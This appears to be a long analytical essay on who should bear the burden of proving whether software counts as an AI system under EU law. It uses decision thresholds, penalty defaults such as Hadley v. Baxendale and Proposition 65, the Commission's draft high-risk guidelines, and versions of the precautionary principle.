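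Errors are also easier to reverse under some duties than others. A clerk can delete a mistaken register entry in a minute, but nobody can recreate three years of missing logs. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that assessors justify the evidence they require based on the severity, distribution and reversibility of errors and on the feasible alternatives. It argues that a label such as "healthcare" or "employment" cannot establish these factors for a particular system.

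Letting vendors rebut the presumption can change the thresholds in the table considerably. If the vendor of a non-AI tool can avoid the licence by spending 3,000 euros on proof, and the proof always works, the threshold for the licence drops from 80% to 0.6%. The threshold for registration stays at about 1%, because a vendor would rather pay 500 euros to register than 3,000 to prove that it doesn't have to. But if the proof fails for one honest vendor in five, the threshold for the licence rises to 45%. A strict default for an expensive duty therefore depends on a rebuttal procedure that seldom fails honest vendors.

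### Who can prove it most cheaply

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, ask how a court can resolve a dispute with the least spending on evidence, leaving aside the harm from wrong decisions. They use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production. In their model, both sides have access to the same evidence and know what it contains, and presenting it costs little compared with what is at stake. The party with the burden then presents the evidence only if it helps their case, and the other party presents nothing. If the party with the burden stays silent, the court can infer that the evidence is against that party.

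The court therefore reaches the right answer whoever has the burden, and only the expense differs. A regulator with the burden spends money when the system is AI, and a vendor with the burden spends money when it is not. The regulator should have the burden if

*p* × the regulator's cost of proof < (1 − *p*) × the vendor's cost of proof.

If an expert inspection costs the regulator 20,000 euros and the vendor can find its records for 3,000, the burden of proof should move to the vendor once *p* exceeds 13%. This threshold has the same form as the error threshold, but uses the costs of proof instead of the costs of mistakes.

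Hay and Spier use the model to explain why plaintiffs usually carry the burden. If 90% of people obey the law and evidence costs the plaintiff 50% more than the defendant, the burden should move only when what the court has already seen is at least six times as likely after a breach as after lawful conduct. A surgical instrument left inside a patient might meet that threshold, but a failed operation alone would not. One side's easier access to evidence can also justify an exception. In the US tax court, taxpayers must prove their case against the revenue service because they know their own finances. A regulator's power to demand documents does not make the two sides equal, because the expense of sifting through the other side's files is also a cost of proof.

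The model fits AI status imperfectly, because a regulator usually does not know what the vendor's records contain. A vendor's silence is also informative only when proving that its system is not AI costs much less than complying with the duty. A vendor that declines to spend 3,000 euros on proof that would spare it a 2-million-euro licence probably has something to hide or has lost its records. If the proof would spare it only a 500-euro registration, its silence shows nothing about the system, because registering is cheaper.

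### How the burden changes behaviour

Rules of proof also affect what firms do before any case reaches court. On Hay and Spier's assumptions, the burden does not affect how careful people are if the legal standard of care is efficient, because careless defendants lose and careful ones win whoever bears it, though they do not claim that this holds in practice. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats litigation as a way to influence conduct and finds that a party has the strongest incentive to behave well when its opponent must prove how it behaved. That supports making a regulator prove that a vendor failed to keep logs. It is less relevant to who should prove whether the tool is AI, because the AI Act does not try to stop vendors from fitting weights to data.

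Kaplow thinks lawyers have never properly justified the 50% standard. A sensible doctor deciding on surgery considers how much the operation helps people who have the disease and harms people who don't, as well as whether the patient is more likely than not to have it. Kaplow argues that decisions about future conduct, such as licences, should follow the same logic. An examiner should be surer that a driver is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary licence. Presuming that a tool is AI when the city buys it is also a decision about the future, and in such cases Kaplow's analysis leads to the threshold formula.

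Fines for past conduct work differently, because their benefit comes from how other vendors act when they expect such fines. Fining a vendor for three years without logs does not recover the logs. Some other vendors start keeping logs, which is deterrence. Others, who sell harmless checklists, leave the market for fear of a mistaken fine, which Kaplow calls chilling. The right standard of proof depends on how many firms of each kind would change their behaviour if the standard changed. The share of real AI systems among the cases that reach the regulator is weak evidence of that. Where the harm is extreme and easy to deter, and few harmless firms would be put off, weak evidence should be enough for a fine. In the opposite case, the regulator should need very strong evidence.

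Demanding more proof can even increase the number of mistaken fines, because harmless firms that had stayed away enter the market and some end up before the regulator. The loss per firm also differs, since a vendor that withdraws a checklist over an expected fine of 5,000 euros would have gained less than that from selling it, while an authority that wrongly refuses a licence may stop a tool worth far more. Many duties have both kinds of effect, because a firm that expects to need a licence may never develop the product. Kaplow would add the two sets of costs and benefits.

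### Unknown probabilities

For most categories nobody knows *p*. In 2021 the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe could not classify 69 of 628 German AI start-ups and rated 25.4% of the rest as high-risk. It judged each start-up by its riskiest use, so its figure is not directly comparable with the Commission's. An earlier study of the draft law, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), rated 18% of its sample as high-risk and 40% as unclear, so the true share could have been anything from 18% to 58%. Both studies also began with systems that people already regarded as AI, so they don't help estimate *p* for a product sold as a "rules engine".

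Asking a system's owners whether it is AI does not reliably settle the question. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 out of 20 federal agencies. MeriTalk reported that two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched 11 employees of a large industrial company classify their own systems under the AI Act. They often struggled to tell whether a system met the Act's definition, although this was before the Commission issued its guidelines.

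Even with better statistics, someone would have to choose which ones to use. The benefits tool is at once a public-sector scoring tool, a product sold as a "rules engine" and a program whose scores contain odd decimals, and the share of systems that are AI may differ among these three groups. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

But a legislature only needs to know which side of the threshold *p* is on. If the share for high-risk AI is anywhere between 18% and 58%, it is above the illustrative thresholds for registration and logs and below the one for a licence. Better data would not change those defaults, though it could change the default for a duty with a threshold of 40%.

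### Losses that are hard to price

There is no official figure for *L* either. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that no major regulatory framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. One way around this is to calculate how large *L* must be for presuming AI to be worthwhile. If *p* is 20% and *C* is 30,000 euros, *L* must exceed 120,000 euros, which is 30 euros a claim for a tool that scores 4,000 claims. A city council can debate whether unregulated scoring does at least that much harm per claim on average without agreeing on the exact price of a wrongful fraud check.

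The costs need not be financial. Günther (2026) argues in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* that judges should minimise expected "justice costs". But adding the costs together hides who bears them. The vendor bears *C*, while much of *L* falls on people who depend on benefits, so a legislature may reasonably give their losses extra weight. Some protections should apply whatever the total. For example, if claimants have a legal right to reasons, they should get them even when giving reasons costs more than it saves.

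Catastrophic losses are harder to handle because *L*, an average over all real AI systems in the category, depends on how often a disaster happens as well as how bad it is. Suppose a disaster would cost 10 billion euros and *C* is 30,000. If one unregulated system in 100,000 causes a disaster, *L* is 100,000 euros and the threshold is 23%. If one in 1,000 does, *L* is 10 million euros and the threshold is 0.3%. Nobody has the data to choose between those rates for a kind of disaster that has never happened, so the formula cannot produce a reliable threshold. Precautionary rules are one response, since they allow action without a reliable probability.

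### Probabilities that change with the rule

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but firms can change it by responding to a presumption. Suppose 200 of 1,000 scoring tools are AI, and rebuttal costs 3,000 euros and always gives the right answer. The threshold is 1.1%, so the legislature presumes AI. To escape the duties, 192 vendors replace their fitted weights with weights that people chose. Only 0.8% of the tools are now AI, which is below the threshold, so the formula appears to favour dropping the presumption. But if the legislature dropped it, the vendors could switch back.

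The legislature should instead compare the whole market with and without the presumption. Under the presumption, 992 vendors spend about 3 million euros on rebuttal, and regulating the other 8 tools saves about 2.2 million. The presumption is still worthwhile if each of the 192 switches reduces harm by more than 4,250 euros, after deducting the cost of switching. If the new weights wrongly flag as many claimants as before, the switches achieve nothing, and the legislature should regulate the scoring itself.

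Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study a related compliance problem, in which a regulator sees only a system's outputs and wants to set terms under which compliant firms expect to profit and non-compliant firms expect to lose money and so stay away. They prove that no such terms exist unless every random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing.

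Suppose a regulator requires 70% accuracy for men and for women. One model is right 90% of the time for men and 60% for women, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that picks between them at random for each case achieves 75% for both groups and passes, although neither model has improved. Providers can often pass checklists with several separate requirements this way. The regulator can prevent it by failing all such mixtures, but then it will also reject an honest provider whose single model is right 75% of the time for everyone.

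## Penalty defaults that make the developer disclose

The vendor of the benefits tool knows where its weights came from, or can look it up, while a regulator would have to pay for an inspection to find out. A *penalty default* is a default set against the better-informed party so that it will disclose what it knows to escape the default. The American law and economics scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term in a 1989 article on gaps in contracts. They noticed that courts sometimes fill a gap with a harsher term than the parties would have chosen, and suggested that this could be useful because it gives one side a reason to disclose information.

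### The miller and the carrier

Their main example was the 1854 English case *Hadley v. Baxendale*. Geis (2005) recounts the facts in *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale*. Hadley's mill had a broken shaft, and he hired Baxendale to carry it to a manufacturer who needed it as the model for a new one. Baxendale was late, and the mill shut down for five days. The court refused to compensate Hadley for his lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen such an unusual loss.

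Suppose a late delivery costs 90 of a carrier's 100 customers £10 each and the other ten £300 each. If the carrier had to pay every loss in full, the ten would keep quiet, since they would get £300 of cover at the same price as everyone else. The carrier would price each parcel as if a delay cost £39, the average, and would not know which parcels to hurry. Under the court's rule, a customer who keeps quiet can recover only the ordinary £10. The ten now have a reason to say how much they would lose, and the carrier can charge them more and load their parcels first.

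The usual alternative is a *majoritarian* default, which copies what most parties would have agreed to if they had thought about it. It is attractive because few people need to change it. A penalty default, by contrast, is designed to make the informed party opt out.

Full compensation could also lead customers to disclose information, because the 90 with little at stake could say so to get a lower price, but then 90 people would have to speak up instead of ten. In economic theory, the *Hadley* rule is therefore better when a few customers have much more to lose than the rest, as Geis explains, and full compensation may be better when most customers have a lot to lose.

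For AI status, only one of the two possible defaults makes vendors disclose anything. If systems are presumed not to be AI, no vendor will volunteer that its system is, because it would then have to keep logs and carry out risk assessments. A presumption that systems are AI gives vendors of ordinary software a reason to come forward and prove otherwise. If 100 of 1,000 scoring tools are AI, 900 vendors have to file proof so that the regulator can identify the 100. This presumption therefore requires the fewest filings where most systems in the category are AI.

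### The dispute over whether such rules exist

In *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006), the law professor Eric Posner rejected the idea as a description of the law. Ayres replied in *Ya-Huh* (2006) that penalty defaults do exist and should exist. He was also answering the economist Eric Maskin, who had asked whether the idea has a sound theoretical basis. According to the abstracts in Florida State University Law Review's *Volume 33, Number 3*, Ayres took Maskin to be claiming that penalty defaults are inefficient.

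*Hadley* shows why the descriptive dispute is hard to settle. If most customers have little at stake, most would accept limited compensation in return for a low price, so a majoritarian court would choose the same rule. The rule's existence therefore doesn't prove that judges wanted to extract information.

Insurance law may offer a better example. Courts often read an unclear policy term against the insurer that wrote it, which the insurer can avoid by writing clearly. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, argues that this rule fits the description of a penalty default very well but works badly as one, because insurers do not much mind a penalty that falls equally on their competitors and that policyholders end up paying for.

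Posner had earlier objected that nobody could test the economic model of *Hadley*, because it requires knowing how much each buyer stands to lose and then adding up several other effects. Ayres (2003), in *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship*, answered that a simple model can still be valuable as a counterexample to the belief that defaults should always give most people what they want. Geis tried to test the model anyway, using marketing data on what people would pay for a soft drink, a slice of cake and a pen. In simulations of these three markets, the *Hadley* rule did better than full compensation.

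The result can reverse if the buyers with the most at stake are also much more likely to suffer a loss, if speaking up is far more burdensome for them than for others, or if the other buyers get most of the benefit when sellers know whom they are serving. Geis also assumed perfect competition. Cake and pens are very different from software, so the study mainly shows that the question can be measured. A legislature can write a penalty default whether or not judges ever have, and it needs to know when one works.

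### How silence becomes evidence

Suppose the law presumes that scoring tools are AI, with duties that cost 30,000 euros, and a vendor can rebut the presumption for 3,000.

1. The vendor of a hand-made checklist compares the two sums and files its proof.
2. The vendor of a fitted formula has no honest proof to file, so it says nothing.
3. The regulator sees who has filed. Most vendors with good evidence have used it, so the silent group consists largely of vendors whose tools are AI.
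4. The regulator sends its inspectors to the silent group, which gives the remaining vendors of ordinary software another reason to file.

A vendor's silence is stronger evidence that its tool is AI when more vendors of non-AI tools file proof. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tools are AI and none of their vendors file. If 95% of the other 800 vendors file, 240 vendors stay silent, and 83% of them have AI systems. If only half file, 600 stay silent and just a third of them have AI systems, so silence is weak evidence.

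For properties that come in degrees, such as error rates, a regulator can learn from a vendor's silence even without a harsh default. Suppose five vendors' tools wrongly flag 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of honest claimants. The regulator inspects the worse tools more often, and assumes that any vendor that hasn't reported its rate has the average rate of the non-reporting group. That average starts at 6%, so the vendors at 2% and 4% report to avoid extra inspections. The average of the rest is now 8%, so the vendor at 6% reports too. The average rises to 9%, and the vendor at 8% reports. Only the vendor at 10% is left, so the regulator can infer from its silence that its tool is the worst.

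Economists call this unravelling. It relies on each vendor working out what the others will do, and it stops early if reporting costs more than it saves. The vendor at 8% gains only one percentage point by reporting and may not bother. A penalty default is simpler because the regulator assumes 10% until a vendor reports otherwise. Four of the five vendors then gain by reporting straight away, and the vendor at 8% gains two percentage points instead of one.

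### What has to be true of the firm

This reasoning requires that the firm knows the answer and can disclose it easily, that others can check the claim, and that the firm would be penalized for lying. The benefits vendor mostly meets these conditions. Abandoned open-source software may meet none of them. For example, a company might sell cities a product containing a scoring component that a volunteer put online years ago and no longer maintains. The component has 40 weights in a file, with no note on where they came from.

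The benefits vendor probably knows how it got its weights, but the engineers who fitted them may have left. A penalty default at least gives the vendor a reason to search its archive. If the archive is empty but the old case files survive, the vendor could run a standard statistical fit on them and see whether it produces the same weights. Anyone can read the open-source component's code, but only the volunteer knew whether the 40 numbers came from a dataset or from someone's judgement.

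Proof costs the vendor 3,000 euros, much less than complying with the duties. Revealing its trade secret may be the greater loss, which is a reason to let it disclose to the regulator in confidence. The volunteer sells nothing and has no duties to avoid, so they gain nothing even from answering an email. For anyone else, reconstructing the component's history could cost more than treating the component as AI.

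An inspector can check the vendor's minutes by comparing the weights in them with the weights in the software, but a "chosen by hand" comment in the volunteer's file is much harder to verify.

The fine for a false claim has to be large enough to deter lying even though inspectors miss some false claims. Suppose a false claim saves the vendor 30,000 euros. If spot checks catch one false claim in ten, a vendor who lies saves 27,000 euros on average before any fine, so the fine has to exceed 270,000 euros to make lying unprofitable. A vendor with public contracts can pay such a fine and also fears losing the contracts. A fine may be hard to collect from the volunteer, who may be known only by an anonymous username.

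A volunteer's failure to disclose under a penalty default would therefore not be evidence of anything. The default makes more sense if it applies to the company that sells the product. That company cannot recover the lost history either, but it can choose a component with records, replace the weights or accept the duties. If enough companies prefer documented components, their maintainers have a reason to record where their numbers come from.

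### From contracts to environmental law

Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, extended the idea of penalty defaults from contracts to regulation. In a regulatory penalty default, the law sets a harsh requirement and lets a firm escape it by offering an alternative that the regulator approves. The firm may have to produce new information as well as reveal what it already knows. This matters for pollution, and also for software that its developer has never measured.

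Developers have little reason to disclose information to avoid a penalty default if it is weakly enforced. The US Endangered Species Act forbids harming listed animals, and officials count some damage to habitat as harm. In 1982 Congress let landowners avoid the ban by submitting a conservation plan, after developers on San Bruno Mountain near San Francisco offered to restore the habitat of rare butterflies if they could build on part of it. For years hardly anyone else applied, because plans were expensive, approval was uncertain, and the government enforced the ban so inconsistently that violations seemed unlikely to be punished.

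That changed under Bruce Babbitt, the interior secretary in the Clinton administration. Listing the California gnatcatcher, a small songbird, threatened development across a fast-growing part of southern California, and landowners began to negotiate. By September 2001 the government had negotiated more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres. To get approval, landowners had to supply species counts and details of vegetation that the agency could hardly have collected itself. Some of them thought the process looked like extortion, and Karkkainen admits that the distinction is a fine one. A regulator of scoring tools would be engaging in extortion if it set duties far above what the risk could justify just to make vendors disclose information.

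Firms can also escape a harsh default by changing what they do, while disclosing little. US federal agencies must write a long environmental impact statement for any project that would significantly affect the environment. Many avoid it by adding protective measures until the effects are no longer significant. Karkkainen thinks this arguably serves the law's purpose, since it reduces harm. Critics reply that the agency picks these measures without the full study that would show whether they are the right ones. The same criticism applies to vendors that replace fitted weights with hand-picked ones to escape a presumption.

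### Proposition 65

Karkkainen's model case is Proposition 65, which California's voters passed in 1986. A business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before exposing anyone to a chemical that the state has listed as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The penalty for a violation is up to $2,500 a day, and both public prosecutors and private citizens can sue. A business is exempt if it shows that the exposure poses no significant risk, which for carcinogens means no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime.

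The firm carries the burden of proof. In one case, plaintiffs sued dentists who had not warned patients about mercury in their fillings. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that the fillings were harmful, but the court held that the dentists had to prove the fillings posed no significant risk. Cranor notes in the *Indiana Law Journal* that this is unusual for a law that applies to products already on sale. Such laws tend to make the government prove the risk, while laws that screen products before sale, such as the EU's REACH chemicals law, put more of the work on the manufacturer.

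A polluting factory often can't work out how much risk it creates or who is exposed. Even if it advertises a warning in a newspaper, it may face a lawsuit claiming that the advertisement reached the wrong neighbourhoods. But if the state sets a numerical safe level for a chemical, a factory that stays below it doesn't have to give a warning, so firms that would fight such limits elsewhere had a reason to help write them and to hand over toxicity data. California set nearly 300 of these limits, much faster than under conventional regulation and, according to a 1997 study that Karkkainen cites, without a single legal challenge.

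A presumption about scoring tools could have a similar way out. The regulator might announce that a tool counts as ordinary software if it has no more than 20 weights, all whole numbers, and a dated record of who chose each one. Vendors would press for a generous standard, but they would need to provide evidence to get any standard. A firm can also check whether a chemical triggers Proposition 65 by looking at the state's list. A public authority's use of a tool to score people is nearly as easy to establish.

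Manufacturers also took lead out of taps, ceramics, crystal glassware and the foil caps on wine bottles to avoid printing a warning. The effect on pollution is less certain. David Roe, who co-wrote the law, credits it with an 85% fall in California's air emissions of carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally. Other laws and changing attitudes to pollution also affected emissions in those years and may explain some of the difference. *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* adds that Proposition 65 spread information about chemicals between businesses in markets that previously had little of it. The equivalent for scoring tools would be a city learning from its supplier where the weights came from, even if no claimant ever reads about it.

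The law is better known for the warning labels found everywhere in California. A firm that posts a warning doesn't have to measure anyone's exposure, so if a sign is cheap and proof is expensive, it will post the sign to be safe. The public then learns only that the firm preferred not to measure the exposure. Coffee nearly ended up with such a warning. According to an opinion piece in the Orange County Register, a Los Angeles judge agreed in 2018 that coffee should carry a cancer warning because of acrylamide. The state agency then overturned the requirement, citing more than 1,000 studies that had found no significant link between coffee and cancer.

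Boardman's point about insurers helps explain why some firms reformulated while others might just post signs. A warning on one brand of crystal sends buyers to another brand, so the maker has a reason to remove the lead. If every café has to post the same sign, customers can't avoid it by going elsewhere, and the sign costs a café almost nothing. Similarly, if an "AI system" label on scoring tools carried no duties, cautious vendors would put it on everything, and a city clerk could no longer use it to pick out the tools that need checking.

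The critics have had some success. Karkkainen notes that Proposition 65 has few imitators, and similar bills failed in Ohio, New York, Massachusetts, Illinois and Texas.

### A penalty default for harms

Yew and Hadfield-Menell (2022) applied penalty defaults to AI in *A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation for AI Systems*. Their proposal aims to get developers to disclose and reduce harms in advance, not to settle whether a system counts as AI.

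For the benefits tool, a default rule with that aim might make the vendor pay for every wrongful fraud check. The vendor could avoid part of this liability if, before the sale, it measured how often the tool flags honest claimants, gave the city the results and corrected the faults it found. Like the rules on conduct that Casey and Lemley prefer, this one could apply whether or not the tool is AI.

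Disclosing the harm a tool will do is harder for the vendor than disclosing where its weights came from, because the harm has to be estimated and the estimate may be wrong through no fault of the vendor. A vendor may also prefer not to test if a bad result would become evidence against it in court. The law therefore has to leave vendors better off if they test and report than if they remain ignorant, for example by limiting liability for the faults a vendor reports and leaving it unlimited for those a proper test would have found. It would also have to specify which tests are enough.

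### Broadly marketed systems in the EU's draft guidelines

The AI Act classifies many systems as high-risk according to their *intended purpose*, which depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This gives the provider of a general system a reason to be vague. A city might buy an assistant that the provider advertises for "any office task" and then use it to rank benefit claims by likelihood of fraud. The provider could later point out that it never mentioned benefits.

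Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as intended for high-risk uses, and therefore as high-risk, if the provider's materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or marketing effectively promote them. The provider has to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

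The paragraph works as a penalty default, although it applies only to systems that already count as AI and so does not address the vendor's "rules engine". The provider knows which customers it is courting, and it takes on the heavier duties if its materials are vague but avoids them if they clearly exclude high-risk uses. This differs from the presumptions in the Platform Work Directive, because the Commission mentions no way for a provider with vague materials to escape the duties by proving that no customer uses the system for anything high-risk, so the provider has to change the materials.

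An exclusion gives the city limited but useful information, because a buyer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties under the Act. Like the carrier in *Hadley*, the city can see a risk before accepting it, and can look for a product whose provider will accept responsibility for that use. But the city can't learn from the exclusion how accurately the assistant ranks claims. A provider that writes "not for benefit decisions" is mostly deciding the system's intended purpose, whereas a vendor that produces its minutes reveals a fact that already existed. Paragraph 12 also doesn't require the provider to send the exclusion to anyone, whereas a provider that relies on the Act's exemption for certain listed uses must register its system.

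The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) advises providers of multi-purpose systems to make sure that their documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. This advice concerns presentation, although the firm summarises the draft as being about substance rather than presentation. Editing documents costs very little compared with meeting the high-risk duties, so many providers will probably add similar exclusions, including some whose systems would have served those uses well.

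Refusing to accept bare disclaimers does make the wording harder to fake. *Regulating Opt Out* (Ayres, 2012) calls the rules for leaving a default "altering rules", and argues that lawmakers should weigh the burden of leaving against the harm from mistakes. Consistency is easy for a provider that has no interest in welfare offices. A provider that wants them as customers has to take the case study about fraud detection off its website and stop its sales staff from mentioning it, and if it refuses, it reveals that welfare offices are part of its market.

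The test works less well for a chatbot that is widely known to be able to rank a list of claims. Its provider doesn't need a case study to show this, and could exclude benefit decisions in every document while welfare offices kept using the chatbot for them. The draft distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a provider with consistent materials could argue that this use falls outside the system's purpose, even if the provider expected it. A provider could also exploit this gap by splitting a product in two or renaming it.

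The wording may still change. According to Secure Privacy (2026), the extended consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines will not bind the Court of Justice. The duties for listed high-risk uses apply only from 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how providers behave under them.

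The Commission could get more information by asking providers for more than the wording of their exclusions. A provider that rules out use for benefit decisions, for example, could have to state how it would detect or block such use and what it knows about customers who ignore the exclusion. An inspector could test the answer by opening an account in the name of a welfare office and uploading invented benefit claims.

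## Precaution when the evidence is thin

A penalty default makes vendors disclose what they know, but it helps little when nobody knows the answer. The volunteer who put 40 unexplained weights online may have forgotten where they came from, and perhaps nobody has measured whether a new tool does better than a crude rule. A *precautionary rule* permits or requires protective action before anyone has proved harm or danger. Such rules come mainly from environmental and health law, where officials often have to decide about a chemical or food additive years before the science is complete. They are based on the precautionary principle, a name people use for several different claims.

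### Three versions of the principle

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments declared that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much or because it has more urgent problems.

The Wingspread statement, published by an American environmental health network in 1998 and quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, goes further. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. Separately, it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

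| Version | What it requires | Applied to the benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| No excuse (Rio) | Officials may not refuse to act merely because the evidence is incomplete | The regulator cannot close the file just because nobody has proved that the tool is AI |
| Act on a threat (Wingspread, first demand) | Officials take precautions once they have some evidence of a threat | The regulator shows that the tool may be AI and may harm claimants, and the vendor starts keeping logs |
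| Prove safety first (Wingspread, second demand) | The proponent must show that the activity is safe | The vendor cannot sell the tool until it has proved its case |

Only "prove safety first" shifts the burden of proof to the vendor, which cannot sell until it has shown that its system is safe. Under "act on a threat", the regulator needs less evidence than usual, but if it has none, the vendor can carry on as before without offering any evidence itself.

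Most experts agree that the precautionary principle does not in itself call for reversing the burden of proof, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015). EU practice fits that view. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that consumers usually have to show that a product on the market is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Those products need approval before sale, so the law treats them as dangerous until a business has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows officials to put the burden on producers in other cases, but adds that "this cannot be made a general rule".

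### The argument for treating a doubtful system as AI

A precautionary argument for making the benefits vendor keep logs has four premises:

1. If the tool is an AI system and nobody applies the AI rules to it, it could plausibly do serious harm.
2. The available evidence does not settle whether it is an AI system.
3. The duty to keep logs is bearable, even for a vendor whose tool turns out to be ordinary software.
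4. When serious harm is plausible, the evidence is insufficient and the duty is bearable, the duty should apply until someone resolves the doubt.

The vendor should therefore keep logs now. This is an "act on a threat" argument, and it becomes a "prove safety first" argument only if resolving the doubt is the vendor's responsibility.

The first premise is true in one sense, since a family can lose its home when a payment is wrongly stopped. But the harm comes from wrong scores, which weights picked by caseworkers can also produce. The precautionary principle addresses doubt about whether something is dangerous, not doubt about whether it belongs in a legal category. Doubt about the category justifies precaution only if systems inside it are more dangerous than similar ones outside it, or if its duties are especially good at preventing the harm. For the benefits tool, the argument may instead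 support logs for any scoring of claimants, however the vendor set the weights. The argument fits better when lawmakers define a category by what a system can do, because doubt about status is then largely doubt about danger.

Precaution is most useful when finding out whether a system counts as AI requires research or testing that nobody has done yet. If the vendor's archive holds the answer, the regulator should ask for it before applying a precautionary duty. If the dispute is about what "infers" means, a duty that applies "until someone resolves the doubt" could last until the EU's Court of Justice rules.

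The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and "bearable" is vague. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has proposed a stricter version, summarised in Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. It recommends a precaution when nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe, it costs very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Hardly anyone would disagree, but critics answer that such easy cases need no principle and that real policy involves hard trade-offs. Keeping logs for the benefits tool is already a harder case, because 30,000 euros is not a minimal cost and logs do not guarantee that anyone will notice a faulty score.

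When officials can estimate how likely a system is to be AI, they can use the threshold formula to decide when a cost is worth bearing. Without probabilities, they have to choose among rules that can contradict each other. Suppose a licence costs 2 million euros and, if the system is AI, reduces the harm from 3 million to half a million. With a licence, the total loss is 2 million if the system is ordinary software and 2.5 million if it is AI. Without a licence, the losses are zero and 3 million respectively.

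The *maximin* rule picks the option with the least bad worst case, which is the licence, because 2.5 million is less than 3 million. *Minimax regret* picks the option that can fall least short of the best choice. Requiring a licence can turn out 2 million worse than not requiring one, while not requiring one can turn out only half a million worse, so this rule rejects the licence. Writers on precaution have defended both rules. Steel points out that a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to two conflicting rules. Citing "precaution" therefore does not by itself give a legislature a reason to require licences for doubtful systems.

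### Does precaution condemn itself?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of strong versions of the precautionary principle. In *Precautions & nature*, he objects that the principle "threatens to be paralyzing, forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Precautions carry risks of their own, so a principle that forbids risky steps also forbids many precautions.

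The objection also applies to AI status. SPIDeRR, a questionnaire that estimates a person's chance of rheumatic disease, may or may not be an AI system. If a precautionary rule imposed duties that its research group could not afford, the group might withdraw it. Some patients might then wait longer for a diagnosis, and untreated inflammation can damage joints permanently. Preventing serious harm would therefore be a reason both to impose the duties and to drop them.

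Steel describes a dilemma for defenders of precaution. Critics call the weak "no excuse" version trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and the strong versions incoherent for Sunstein's reason. Steel rejects several common ways out:

- Some defenders require a minimum of evidence before the principle applies. But the evidence that a precaution is harmful may also reach that minimum, and then the principle again recommends both for and against it.
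- Others would consider only the danger that prompted the precaution. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is guarding against infection, on this view, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a significant harm that the decision may cause.
- A further reply is that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. This doesn't help either, because a regulation is something a government does, so any harm from it is harm the government has caused.

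Steel's own answer relies on *proportionality*, the idea that a precaution should match how plausible and how severe the threat is. He divides it into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that officials should prefer the less costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement.

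Suppose the regulator adopts the version "if some evidence suggests that a practice will make people lose benefits wrongly, restrict it". A ban on the benefits tool would fail the consistency test if there is some evidence that caseworkers make more mistakes without the tool, because the rule would then be a reason against the ban as well as for it. Requiring logs would pass, since nobody has evidence that keeping logs makes people lose benefits. A monthly outside audit would pass too, but logs are more efficient if they are enough to find and correct the faulty scores. For SPIDeRR, the consistent choice might be a short public description of how researchers set the weights, which would not drive the questionnaire out of use.

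Steel's reply to the charge of incoherence is good, but it leaves officials with much to decide. They can adjust how much evidence and how much harm a version of the precautionary principle requires. A version that requires strong evidence will seldom rule out its own precautions, but it will also cover few systems whose status as AI is unclear. Officials can compare the efficiency of two measures only after someone has decided how much protection is enough.

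Steel also thinks the weak version of the precautionary principle does more than critics admit, because it excludes any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. The default in an AI law with no provision for unclear cases comes close to such a rule, because doubt about whether a system counts as AI can block every duty that depends on that status, however serious the possible harm.

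### What EU law requires before officials act

The EU's courts accepted precaution before the Commission wrote its guidance. In 1998, during the mad cow disease crisis, the Court of Justice upheld a ban on British beef exports. It ruled that when a risk to health is uncertain, institutions may act before its "reality and seriousness" become fully apparent.

Under the Commission's communication, officials must first identify the possible harmful effects, then obtain a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible and describes what remains uncertain. If the evaluation cannot determine the risk with enough certainty, they make a political decision about whether to act. They can legitimately decide to do nothing or to fund research. Any measure must be proportionate, consistent with how the EU treats similar risks, and based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not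 acting, and it must not aim at zero risk.

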